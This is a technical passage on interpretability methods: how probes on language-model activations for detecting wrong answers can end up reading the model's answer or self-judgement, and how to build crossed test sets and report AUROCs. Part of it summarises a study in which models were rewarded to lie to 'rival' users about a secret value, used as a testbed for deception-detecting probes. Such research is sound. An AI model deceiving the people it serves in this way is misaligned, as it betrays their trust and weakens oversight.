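Accuracy is less reliable than AUROC here. With the right threshold, a linear probe can classify three of the four rows correctly, which gives 75% accuracy on balanced data. That accuracy is therefore no evidence of a direction for the XOR. Participants in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* raised this point about one small model, on which probe accuracy for an XOR mostly stayed at or below 75%. Another participant tried to reproduce the post's results on a different model and got no higher than 75%.

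In this notation, the mismatch direction that a linear error probe needs represents the product of *a* and *g*, which is +1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong. There is some reason to expect this direction to be strong, since representing whether a claim matches the facts may be useful to a model.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives another reason why a probe may read the answer instead of the error, even when a direction for the error exists. It analyzed a toy network in which linear readouts could recover both a plain feature and the XOR of two features. The largest weight was 4 for the plain feature and about 13.3 for the XOR. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, so the paper predicts that they will tend to learn the plain feature when both fit the labels, as they do on an all-"no" slice.

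### Correctness and self-judgement

A probe might also read self-judgement, the model's later verdict on its own answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu separated it from correctness with algebra that also works for the emitted answer. Crossing the two gives four cells:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
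| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Let $\mu_A$ be the average activation in cell A, and so on. Lu took the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it, and defined three directions:

$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$

$W_{\text{meta}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right]$

$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$

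$W_{\text{meta}}$ compares endorsed answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed, and $W_{\text{truth}}$ compares correct answers with wrong ones while holding the judgement fixed. Adding them cancels $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ and gives $W_{\text{mix}}$. So a probe fitted only on cells A and D, where the judgement was right, learns the sum of the two directions.

You can find out which part dominates by testing on cells B and C, where correctness ranks B higher and self-judgement ranks C higher. Under $W_{\text{mix}}$, the average score in C minus the average score in B works out as

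$W_{\text{mix}} \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_B) = \lVert W_{\text{meta}} \rVert^2 - \lVert W_{\text{truth}} \rVert^2$

The longer of the two directions therefore decides the order.

An ordinary probe can pick up self-judgement even though it isn't trained on self-judgement labels. On math problems in Lu's sample, for example, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones. The difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers therefore includes some of the difference between endorsed and rejected ones. That helps explain why the directions Lu fitted to correctness labels alone ranked C above B, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

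Separating the directions didn't produce a clean correctness probe either. Lu fitted them on math problems and tested them on questions about which actor played a film role, then did the reverse. The table gives AUROCs for predicting self-judgement with $W_{\text{meta}}$ and correctness with $W_{\text{truth}}$ on cells B and C, averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | $W_{\text{meta}}$, math to films | $W_{\text{truth}}$, math to films | $W_{\text{meta}}$, films to math | $W_{\text{truth}}$, films to math |
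|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

Every $W_{\text{truth}}$ score is below 0.5. On held-out questions from the same subject, seven of the eight $W_{\text{truth}}$ scores are also below 0.5 (the exception is Llama-3.1-8B on math, at 0.693), so the change of subject isn't the only reason for the low scores.

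Comparing within cells removes the correlation between the two labels, but the two directions can still point partly the same way. A separate analysis of all four cells suggests that they did. Lu compared answers to the same question and found that scores along $W_{\text{truth}}$ rose with correctness, but more with self-judgement. In the regression, they rose by 0.10 to 0.23 standard deviations per unit of correctness and by 0.35 to 0.69 per unit of self-judgement.

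The conflict test can also give a low score to a probe that is useful for finding errors. Suppose a model has a single noisy internal estimate of whether its answer is right, and it endorses the answer when the estimate is high and rejects it when the estimate is low. Every mistake it endorses then has a higher estimate than every correct answer it rejects. A probe that read this estimate perfectly would score 0.0 for correctness on cells B and C, even if it ranked the model's answers well overall. A score below 0.5 on those cells therefore shows that a direction follows the model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the direction is useless for finding errors.

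The cases are also heavily selected. Lu sampled eight answers per question and kept a question only if they included a right answer and a wrong one and the model was at least 70% sure of its judgement on both. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced 17,856 film questions to 912. Some groups were small, such as the 104 correct math answers that OLMo-3-7B rejected. The results don't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use. They also cover only differences of means, not logistic regression or nonlinear probes.

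### The same algebra for the emitted answer

Self-judgement is distinct from the emitted answer, since a model can endorse its answer whether it says that 91 is prime or that it isn't. Lu's math and film answers varied from question to question, so a probe would have gained little there from reading the answer alone. A probe that passes a within-answer test could still be reading self-judgement.

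But you can replace endorsed and rejected with "yes" and "no" and use the same formulas. The two directions become:

$W_{\text{answer}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{\text{correct yes}} - \mu_{\text{correct no}}) + (\mu_{\text{wrong yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong no}})\right]$

$W_{\text{error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{\text{wrong yes}} - \mu_{\text{correct yes}}) + (\mu_{\text{wrong no}} - \mu_{\text{correct no}})\right]$

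On questions about composite numbers, the truth is always "no", so each answer is either a wrong "yes" or a correct "no". A difference-of-means probe fitted on these answers learns $\mu_{\text{wrong yes}} - \mu_{\text{correct no}}$, which equals $W_{\text{answer}} + W_{\text{error}}$.

The questions about primes, where the truth is always "yes", then serve as the conflict test. Their cells are wrong "no" and correct "yes". If we freeze the probe and run it on them, the average score for the wrong answers minus the average for the correct ones is

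$\lVert W_{\text{error}} \rVert^2 - \lVert W_{\text{answer}} \rVert^2$

So the reversal described earlier will happen if the activations differ more between "yes" and "no" than between right and wrong. The probe will then, on average, score correct answers on the primes as more likely to be errors than wrong ones. If the activations differ more between right and wrong, the probe will still score wrong answers higher on average, even though its training data could not separate the two signals.

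The ground truth cancels out of $W_{\text{error}}$. Going from correct to wrong changes the truth from "yes" to "no" among the "yes" answers and from "no" to "yes" among the "no" answers, so averaging the two differences removes the effect. If the activations contained only separate linear codes for the answer and the truth, $W_{\text{error}}$ would be zero apart from sampling noise. It is therefore a useful test for a direction that represents the mismatch between them.

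You can compute $W_{\text{error}}$ only if you have examples in all four cells, including enough of the rarer kind of mistake. In the 1,000-question example, the average for wrong "no" answers comes from 20 examples but has the same weight as the average over 720 correct ones, so a few unusual questions could noticeably change the direction. With more than two possible answers, you can subtract the correct average from the wrong average within each answer, then average the differences.

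### Adjusting scores for the answer

If you already have a probe, you can regress its scores on the variables you want to rule out and compute AUROC on the residuals. Lu adjusted for the answer's length and probability this way, which left a gap of 0.180 to 0.751 between the two directions' AUROCs in the eight transfers. On multiple-choice questions, adding the answer letter to the regression left 15 of 16 gaps positive.

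For a yes/no probe, regressing the score on the answer amounts to subtracting the average "yes" score from the score of each "yes" and the average "no" score from the score of each "no". A probe that reads only the answer then scores zero on everything, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. The subtraction doesn't change the order of scores within each answer, so the within-answer AUROC stays the same. This method is simple and uses all the pairs, but the adjusted different-answer pairs are harder to interpret than the same-answer ones.

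A regression removes only the effects you include in it. An example is the probe that combines the wording with the answer in the test set with two wordings. If you regress its scores on both variables, the residuals are 0.42 and 1.26 for the two kinds of wrong answer and −0.18 and −0.14 for the two kinds of correct answer, so the AUROC is still 1.0. The probe's shortcut is the combination of the two variables, so the regression also needs a term for their product. Adding that term makes every residual zero.

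### Removing the answer from the activations

You can also remove the answer before fitting the probe. Take the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers, scale it to length 1 and call it $u$. Then subtract each activation vector's component in that direction:

$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$

Afterwards, the average activation is the same for both answers. A logistic regression trained on those vectors to predict the answer will do no better than predicting the overall share of "yes" answers every time.

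*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses a more general version on models of brain recordings. It computes the covariance between the activations and the variables to be removed, then projects out all the directions this covariance spans. This simplifies LEACE, a common method that also accounts for how the activation entries vary with one another.

On skewed data, this can also remove part of the error signal. In the 1,000-question example, 69% of the "yes" answers are wrong but only 3% of the "no" answers are, so the difference between their averages includes much of the difference between wrong and correct answers. Using $W_{\text{answer}}$ instead avoids mixing the labels. But if the answer and error directions overlap, removing one still shortens the other.

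Removal can also be incomplete, because a nonlinear probe may still detect the answer from how the activations are spread out, even when the averages match. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove these nonlinear traces, then trains new classifiers of several kinds to detect what is left. On a dataset of short biographies, the classifiers predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common one. On another dataset, the best classifier was still about 7 points above chance.

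A single direction can also miss much of what a model uses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether models notice concepts that researchers insert into their activations. For concepts the model usually noticed, replacing the component along a difference-of-means direction reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except that component reduced it to 44.4%, so the rest of the activation mattered almost as much.

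After you remove a direction, it's worth checking that the answer is gone and that the effect is specific to that direction. You can test the first by training a new answer probe on the edited activations, preferably of the same type as your error probe, and the second by removing a random direction and comparing the effects. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) scales its random removals to match the real ones. In the last layer it reports for the language model BERT, removing negation reduced the distance between paired sentences by about 10%, while the random removals had almost no effect.

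If the error probe's score drops after you remove the answer from the activations, the probe may have relied on the answer, or the removal may have damaged a real error signal. A score that stays high is more informative, especially if you measure it among examples where the model gave the same answer. When the correct answer is always "no", however, any linear probe's score must drop, because removing every linear trace of the answer also removes every linear trace of the error.

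## Building a test set in which the correct answer varies

A yes/no test of an error probe needs wrong "yes" answers, wrong "no" answers, and correct answers of both kinds. A test set with useful numbers of all four is called a crossed test set. It lets you compute an AUROC separately for the "yes" answers and the "no" answers, and so check whether the same probe detects mistakes in both. You control the ground truth by choosing the questions, but the answers depend on the model, so most of the work is collecting the rarer kind of mistake.

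### Fill all four cells

The cheapest way to vary the correct answer is to reverse the question, and to do so for both kinds of item:

| Question | Ground truth |
|---|---|
| Is 91 a prime number? | no |
| Is 91 a composite number? | yes |
| Is 97 a prime number? | yes |
| Is 97 a composite number? | no |

If every number in the set were composite, the wording alone would predict the answer, as in the earlier example with two ways of asking about a dog. When the set includes both primes and composites, neither the wording nor the number predicts the answer by itself.

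Researchers have similarly used negated statements to study truth probes, which classify supplied statements as true or false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, examined why probes fitted on affirmative statements ("Berlin is the capital of Germany") may fail on negated ones ("Berlin is not the capital of Germany"). They found two relevant directions in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The other also separates them, but the order of true and false is reversed for negated statements. If all the statements are affirmative, both directions fit the labels, so a probe can learn a mixture of the two. Adding negated statements makes it possible to distinguish the two directions.

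*Truth is Universal* fitted a classifier on both kinds of statement. According to a summary of the paper, the classifier was 95% accurate in scenarios where the model itself lied, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The general direction might still be a combination of other features, according to the same summary.

A probe fitted on one-sided data can fail badly in some layers and work in others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, while in the middle layers the probes worked on both kinds of statement. By layer 8, the probes were already almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements, so a test using only affirmative statements would not have revealed the problem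 at that layer.

Reversing questions isn't always practical, and it doesn't stop the two truth classes from differing in other ways. If all your composites have two digits and all your primes have five, a probe can use the size of the number. Matching items across the classes, for example by pairing 91 with 97, helps prevent this.

The same approach works for other features that go along with errors. ConfabQA, the 784-question set introduced in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applies it to the training cutoff by including the obscure older questions described earlier. Qwen3-1.7B answered the set as follows:

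| Questions | Correct | Wrong or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 393 |

Without the obscure questions, a predictor that detected only whether a question was from after the cutoff would have an AUROC of 0.68. Adding them lowers this only to 0.66, because most of the failures are still on post-cutoff questions. The obscure questions help mainly by making it practical to test on pre-cutoff questions alone, which now have 140 correct answers and 156 wrong ones.

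The probe was 84.8% accurate on those questions, but a baseline using features of the question and its expected difficulty reached 81.8%. That gap is smaller than the variation between test folds, so removing the cutoff as a shortcut left other shortcuts that worked almost as well.

The categories also need checking. According to the dataset's own dates, 107 of the 488 "post-cutoff" answers were already true before the stated cutoff, though some of those dates are wrong too.

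A small trial run can show which cells will stay empty. An earlier version of ConfabQA included sports, but the model got all 26 sports questions wrong or refused to answer them. ConfabQA no longer includes sports, because a correctness probe restricted to that subject would have had no correct answers to learn from.

You can also sample several answers to each question, since a model that usually answers "no" may sometimes answer "yes". *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* sampled 32 answers per question. For testing, it kept at most one correct and one wrong answer to each question, so that no question dominated the score.

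Sampling several answers to each question has two limitations. Twenty wrong answers to one question are weak evidence of how the probe will do on other questions, so any bootstrap should resample questions instead of individual answers. Also, if you take the activations before the model starts its answer, they are the same for every sample of a given prompt, so the probe has to give the correct and wrong samples the same score.

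### Vary the symbol for each answer

In a crossed test set, "yes" is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but it is always the same word. To separate the meaning of an answer from the token that expresses it, you can assign the symbols at random. For example, you might ask the model to reply K if a number is prime and L if it isn't, then swap the letters or use a different pair in the next prompt.

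*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses random codes of this kind in the secret-bit game described earlier. In one trial, the system prompt states that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value, and tells the model to reply L for 0 or K for 1. The author, Dylan Jayabahu, records four labels:

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
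| truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| action | the answer the game prescribes: the true bit for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| token | which letter expresses the prescribed answer: 0 for the earlier one in the alphabet, 1 for the later | 0 | 1 |
| emitted | the model's actual answer, converted back to a bit | varies | varies |

The main probe in this study is a truth probe, which predicts whether the secret bit is 1 rather than whether the model's answer is false. But its labels have the same structure as those in the yes/no problem. The truth label matches the action label with allies and is its opposite with rivals, just as the error label matches the "yes" label when the correct answer is "no" and is its opposite when the correct answer is "yes".

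Because the letters change on every trial, "token" was almost uncorrelated with "action" in all the main comparisons. A probe that only detected the upcoming letter would therefore have predicted the prescribed answer poorly. The two kinds of information can also coexist. In a Mistral model, one probe read the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975 at the final layer, and another read the true bit perfectly.

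Random codes don't replace the table of truths and answers, however, because an overall error rate can hide a constant answer and changing the letters doesn't reveal it. Two of the trained models each gave rivals the same value on every trial. The Llama model, for example, told rivals the truth on every trial where the bit was 1 and on none where it was 0. But both models lied to rivals about half the time and used the two letters about equally often, so they seemed to be deceiving rivals inconsistently.

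A code also gives the model an extra instruction to follow. If it correctly identifies 91 as composite but mixes up the letters, its answer will count as wrong for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. It's therefore worth measuring accuracy with and without the code.

### Fit on both truth classes

Jayabahu's main experiment used a Gemma-2-9B model trained further with rewards. The model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying. It gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling the truth. After training, it lied to rivals in every evaluation trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

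Suppose you fit one probe to predict the true bit and another to predict the prescribed answer, using ally trials only. The two sets of labels are identical, so you get the same probe twice, with the same score for every trial. On rival trials, the labels are opposites, so each pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other. Counting ties as half, this gives

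$\text{AUROC}_{\text{action}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$

The two AUROCs must therefore sum to one. Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of layer and experimental setup and found no deviation beyond rounding error, but the result follows from the labels, so the check mainly tests the code. Likewise, if an error probe is fitted where the correct answer is always "no" and tested where it is always "yes", its AUROC for errors and its AUROC for "yes" answers will sum to one.

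The equation doesn't say what either AUROC will be. These are some of the final-layer scores for the true bit on rival trials:

| Model | Lies to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, rewarded (average of 3 runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
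| Llama 8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Ally-only fitting does not determine which of the two labels a probe will track. In the first four rows, the probes mostly tracked the prescribed answer, and in the last two they mostly tracked the truth. The layer also mattered in the rewarded Gemma model, where the ally-fitted probes still tracked the truth well at layer 16 and their scores collapsed only closer to the output. Fitting on both kinds of trial, known as mixed-context fitting, gave a perfect score from layer 4 onward.

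In four of the rewarded models, the mixed-fit probe had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally-fitted probe at the final layer. The mixed-fit probe is therefore not simply the ally-fitted one with its sign reversed, which would give a similarity of −1.

This result has three important limits. First, the mixed fits used about 700 examples and the ally fits about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. More ally trials wouldn't have made the two labels differ, but they might have changed which one the probe followed. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

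The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues and defines the bit as 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. A mixed-fit probe on a Gemma model scored at chance through layer 16 and 1.000 from layer 24, which makes direct copying unlikely. But this model had been instructed to deceive, not trained to do so with rewards. It lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to train a model to play this version using rewards failed.

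The inferred-bit prompts also show why one wording is not enough. Jayabahu normally included the rule in both directions ("more than" and "fewer than"). A probe fitted on prompts with only one direction could succeed by detecting which queue was longer. When the rule was flipped, that probe's AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

Finally, mixed-context fitting needs labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, which you may not have if you are trying to catch a model's first lie. This is less of a problem for error probes on questions with known answers, because once you have collected both kinds of mistake, you can use the answer key to label them.

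### Freeze the probe and score each slice

After fitting the probe, you can keep its weights fixed and score it separately on questions whose correct answer is "no" and questions whose correct answer is "yes". Neither score is very informative alone, but a probe that reads the model's answer instead of its errors can't do well on both. You can also compute the AUROC within each answer as a check.

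Refitting the probe for each slice can hide a reversal, but it can also create an apparent one. Jayabahu showed the latter with 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, ranging from a suggestion that it consider whether revealing the value was wise to a demand that it always lie. The model's weights did not change, and all the probes were fitted only on ally trials.

Refitting the probe for each prompt gave AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. When Jayabahu fitted a probe with one prompt and froze it, the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on each of the other 14 prompts. The two methods disagreed most in the case mentioned earlier, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same activations. The low score was therefore a failure of the refitted probe and wasn't evidence that the model had stopped representing the true bit.

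Differences in the model's behavior don't explain the spread either. With two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe isn't always the better measure. When Jayabahu fitted mixed-context probes on prompts that stated the bit and ran them on prompts where the rewarded Gemma model had to infer it, AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the new prompts reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was there but the original probes couldn't read it.

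If you plan to deploy one probe, the frozen score is the relevant one because it shows whether that probe still works in the new setting. A refitted score shows what you could recover with new labels. Reporting both makes it easier to tell whether the model's activations have changed or only the fitted probe has.

### Report counts and intervals for each cell

Scoring each slice and answer separately means working with smaller samples. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model gave only 20 wrong "no" answers, along with 720 correct ones. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.70 among them. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of $A$ with $m$ wrong and $n$ correct answers:

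$SE = \sqrt{\dfrac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$

$Q_1 = \dfrac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \dfrac{2A^2}{1+A}$

$Q_1$ estimates the probability that two random wrong answers both outrank the same correct one, and $Q_2$ the probability that one wrong answer outranks two correct ones. Here the standard error is about 0.066, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.83, and the probe could be barely better than chance or quite good.

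The next table shows how the standard error changes with the number of answers, keeping the AUROC at 0.70:

| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 720 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 7,200 | 0.066 |
| 80 | 720 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 720 | 0.022 |
| 180 | 80 | 0.033 |

Collecting ten times as many correct answers makes almost no difference, because the 20 errors limit the precision. The number of pairs is a poor guide to precision. The last row shows the "yes" answers from the same example, which form 14,400 pairs, as many as the "no" answers do, but have half the standard error.

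To get 200 wrong "no" answers from a model that errs 20% of the time, you need about 1,000 questions whose correct answer is "yes". The original test set had only 100. Enlarging the whole set in its original proportions would take 10,000 questions, so adding only "yes" questions requires far fewer.

Jayabahu gives a simple rule for checking whether a test is feasible. If a fraction $r$ of trials produces the rarer outcome and you want at least $n_{\min}$ examples of it, you need about

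$N \geq \dfrac{n_{\min}}{r}$

A minimum of 25 examples requires 500 trials at a rate of 5% and 2,500 at 1%. If the outcome never occurs, no number of trials is enough. The rate has to come from the slice you intend to score. In one of Jayabahu's tests, the pooled rate underestimated the number of rare cases by 47%, because the held-out prompts produced more of them than average. Even 25 examples may not be enough, since an AUROC of 0.70 with 25 errors and 720 correct answers would still have a standard error of about 0.06.

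For each emitted answer, a useful report gives the number of different questions, the numbers of wrong and correct answers, and the AUROC with its interval. These counts need to be saved during the experiment. Jayabahu couldn't calculate intervals for the main comparison because the records didn't include the exact test counts for allies and rivals.

An interval that resamples only the test items can also be too narrow, because it treats the fitted probe as fixed. One of Jayabahu's probes for deceptive instructions scored 0.965, with a bootstrap interval from 0.948 to 0.978. Two later runs with more data scored 0.849 and 0.897. When feasible, it helps to refit the probe on different training samples and report how much the score varies.

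### Add a verdict to open-ended answers

You can't build a small table of truths and answers for open-ended questions, because each question may have a different correct answer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* creates a two-way choice with the added verdicts described earlier. The probe's target is 1 if the added word is right:

| Model's answer | Added word | Target |
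|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Each of these four classes makes up a quarter of the training data, so neither the added word alone nor a feature of the answer alone, such as its length, predicts the target. A probe has to combine the word with something about the answer.

The researchers trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. For HaluEval, they used only the questions and had the models write the answers. They compared the four-class probes with conventional ones, which predict correctness from the last token of the answer. Both kinds were small neural networks:

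| Model | Test questions | Four-class AUROC | Conventional AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
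| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, even though two of the three did worse on TriviaQA. You would expect this if conventional labels lead a probe to learn shortcuts specific to one dataset. But the two methods also read the activations at different tokens, and some of their test sets contained different examples. A fairer test would train a conventional probe at the added word.

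The neural networks also beat the linear probes. On TriviaQA, their AUROCs were 0.05 to 0.10 higher than those of the best linear method, linear discriminant analysis, which corrects a difference of means for correlations between vector entries. They did better in five of the six transfer tests. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap, since the probes had between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples.

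A more likely reason is that the target is an XOR-type combination of the answer's correctness and the added verdict. A neural network can learn to detect correctness after "True" and error after "False". A linear probe can't reverse its rule depending on the verdict, so it needs activations that already represent whether the verdict matches the answer. The neural network may therefore be making the comparison itself, and the researchers acknowledge that this could leave it open to shortcuts.

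Balancing the four classes stops answer length from predicting the target alone, but a nonlinear probe can still combine length with the added word. Among examples that end in "True", the target is whether the answer is correct. If short answers are more often correct, they predict a target of 1 after "True" and 0 after "False", and the probe can learn both rules. To rule this out, you would need a baseline that uses the answer's surface features, the added word and their interactions.

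The added word may also be informative in the test sets, because they weren't balanced between correct and wrong answers. For Qwen on PopQA, the published counts imply that up to 72% of the answers could be wrong. If so, always favoring "False" would give an AUROC of 0.72. No probe in the study scored above 0.672 on that set.

Balanced training data doesn't teach a probe to favor "False", but the probe could still do so on unfamiliar questions. Qwen's difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of only 0.54 on TriviaQA validation data but about 0.67 on both new datasets. Favoring "False" would produce this kind of pattern, though the paper doesn't test for it. Computing AUROC separately for the "True" and "False" examples would show whether this happened, because a probe that used only the added word would score 0.5 on each.

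## Choosing where in the text to read the activations

A crossed test set can show that a probe depends on the model's answer. How easily the probe can pick up that answer depends partly on the read position, the token at which you take the activations. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests both the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, because earlier studies disagree about which is more informative. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also has one setting before the answer and one after it. If the model reasons in writing first, you have more positions to choose from:

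| Read position | What the activations may contain about the answer | How to expose an answer reader |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | Sometimes nearly everything, even if written reasoning follows | Try to predict the eventual answer from the same vector |
| During written reasoning | The next option the model will mention, and sometimes the final answer | Try to predict each of them from the same vector |
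| Just before the answer | Enough to produce its first token | Compare with the logits, and score within each answer |
| On the answer | The answer token itself | Fit a probe to the token's initial vector |
| After the answer | The answer, carried forward by attention, and perhaps a judgement of it | Score within each answer, and test for self-judgement |

When a model answers "yes" or "no" immediately, the end of the prompt is also the position just before the answer. Reading the activations "before the model answers" therefore doesn't prevent the probe from reading the answer instead of the error.

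### Just before the answer

The last layer is the most exposed at this position, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that vector. Each possible token has its own output vector $u$, and the token's logit is the dot product of $u$ with the rescaled activations. The gap between the "yes" and "no" logits is

$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot \text{norm}(h)$

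This is a linear probe whose weights are already in the model, so it needs no training on error labels. If the model always picks the more likely of the two tokens, the probe also identifies the model's answer every time.

The coming token isn't guaranteed to be readable at earlier layers, but it often is. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a probe at layer 16 of a 32-layer model couldn't predict which option the model would mention next, but a probe at layer 20 was 91% accurate. An error probe a few layers below the top could therefore still have read the coming word.

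### On the answer and after it

A probe on the answer token can read the answer from the first layer onward, because the activation vector starts out as a representation of that token. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* strips any final period and end-of-message marker so that it reads the activations at the number, actor's name or option letter the model gave.

This position provides a convenient answer-only baseline. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* saves the token's initial vector along with the output of every layer. For a one-token answer, the initial vector identifies the answer and contains nothing else about the question, so a probe on a later layer has to score higher than one fitted to this vector. At the end of a prompt with a fixed template, the initial vector is the same for every question, so the same baseline would score exactly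 0.5.

Even if the token after the answer is a period for every question, its activations can still carry information about the answer, because attention can bring it in from earlier tokens. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that in long outputs, activations at the final token are often noisy because the model has drifted off topic or started repeating itself. It instead uses the last token of the first sentence, as an easier-to-find substitute for the exact-answer tokens that worked best for Orgad and colleagues.

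That substitute also avoids using the answer key to choose the position. A token that matches the key appears in correct answers and usually not in wrong ones, so the position can reveal the label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports this mistake in its own earlier work. On grade-school math problems, the text given to the probe ended at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so where it ended depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

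Cutting the text at the final-answer line has another weakness, because models often state their conclusion earlier. In the same study, 56% of 1,557 answers to a set of logic questions stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe that reads activations up to that line could therefore still be checking an answer the model has already written.

### Before the reasoning starts

Reading earlier helps only if the activations don't yet reveal the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning, and used a difference of means to predict its final answer. They also shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe had to predict the meaning of the answer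 rather than its letter. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

| Task | Lowest of five models | Highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.688 | 0.878 |

The correct answer is "yes" for some test questions and "no" for others, so a probe could score somewhat higher by detecting the correct answer instead of the model's. That can't explain much of a nearly perfect score. Gemma 2 2B was 77% accurate on the anachronism questions, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.997. Suppose the two correct answers were equally common and the model erred equally often on both. In about 18% of the pairs behind that AUROC, the correct answer to both questions would then be "no". Even if every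 misranked pair were among them, the probe would still score about 0.98 on those questions.

On that slice, predicting the answer is the same as predicting the error, so an error probe could score 0.98 before the model had written any reasoning, just by predicting the model's eventual answer.

Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model reasoned. This flipped the answer more often than adding a random direction of the same length, which suggests the direction influences the answer as well as predicting it.

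The logic task had the lowest scores, and written reasoning helped most of the models on it. Other studies also find that the timing depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answers of two large reasoning models early on easy recall questions but found more genuine reasoning on hard science questions. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), almost all reasoning traces start without a guess, and many then jump straight to the final answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that precise answers become readable only near the end of the reasoning, although a rough impression of the answer can appear earlier.

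You therefore need to measure how readable the answer is on your own questions. One way is to fit a second probe at the same token and layer to predict the model's answer. Like the error probe, it needs training data with all four combinations of truth and answer, and a separate score for each truth class.

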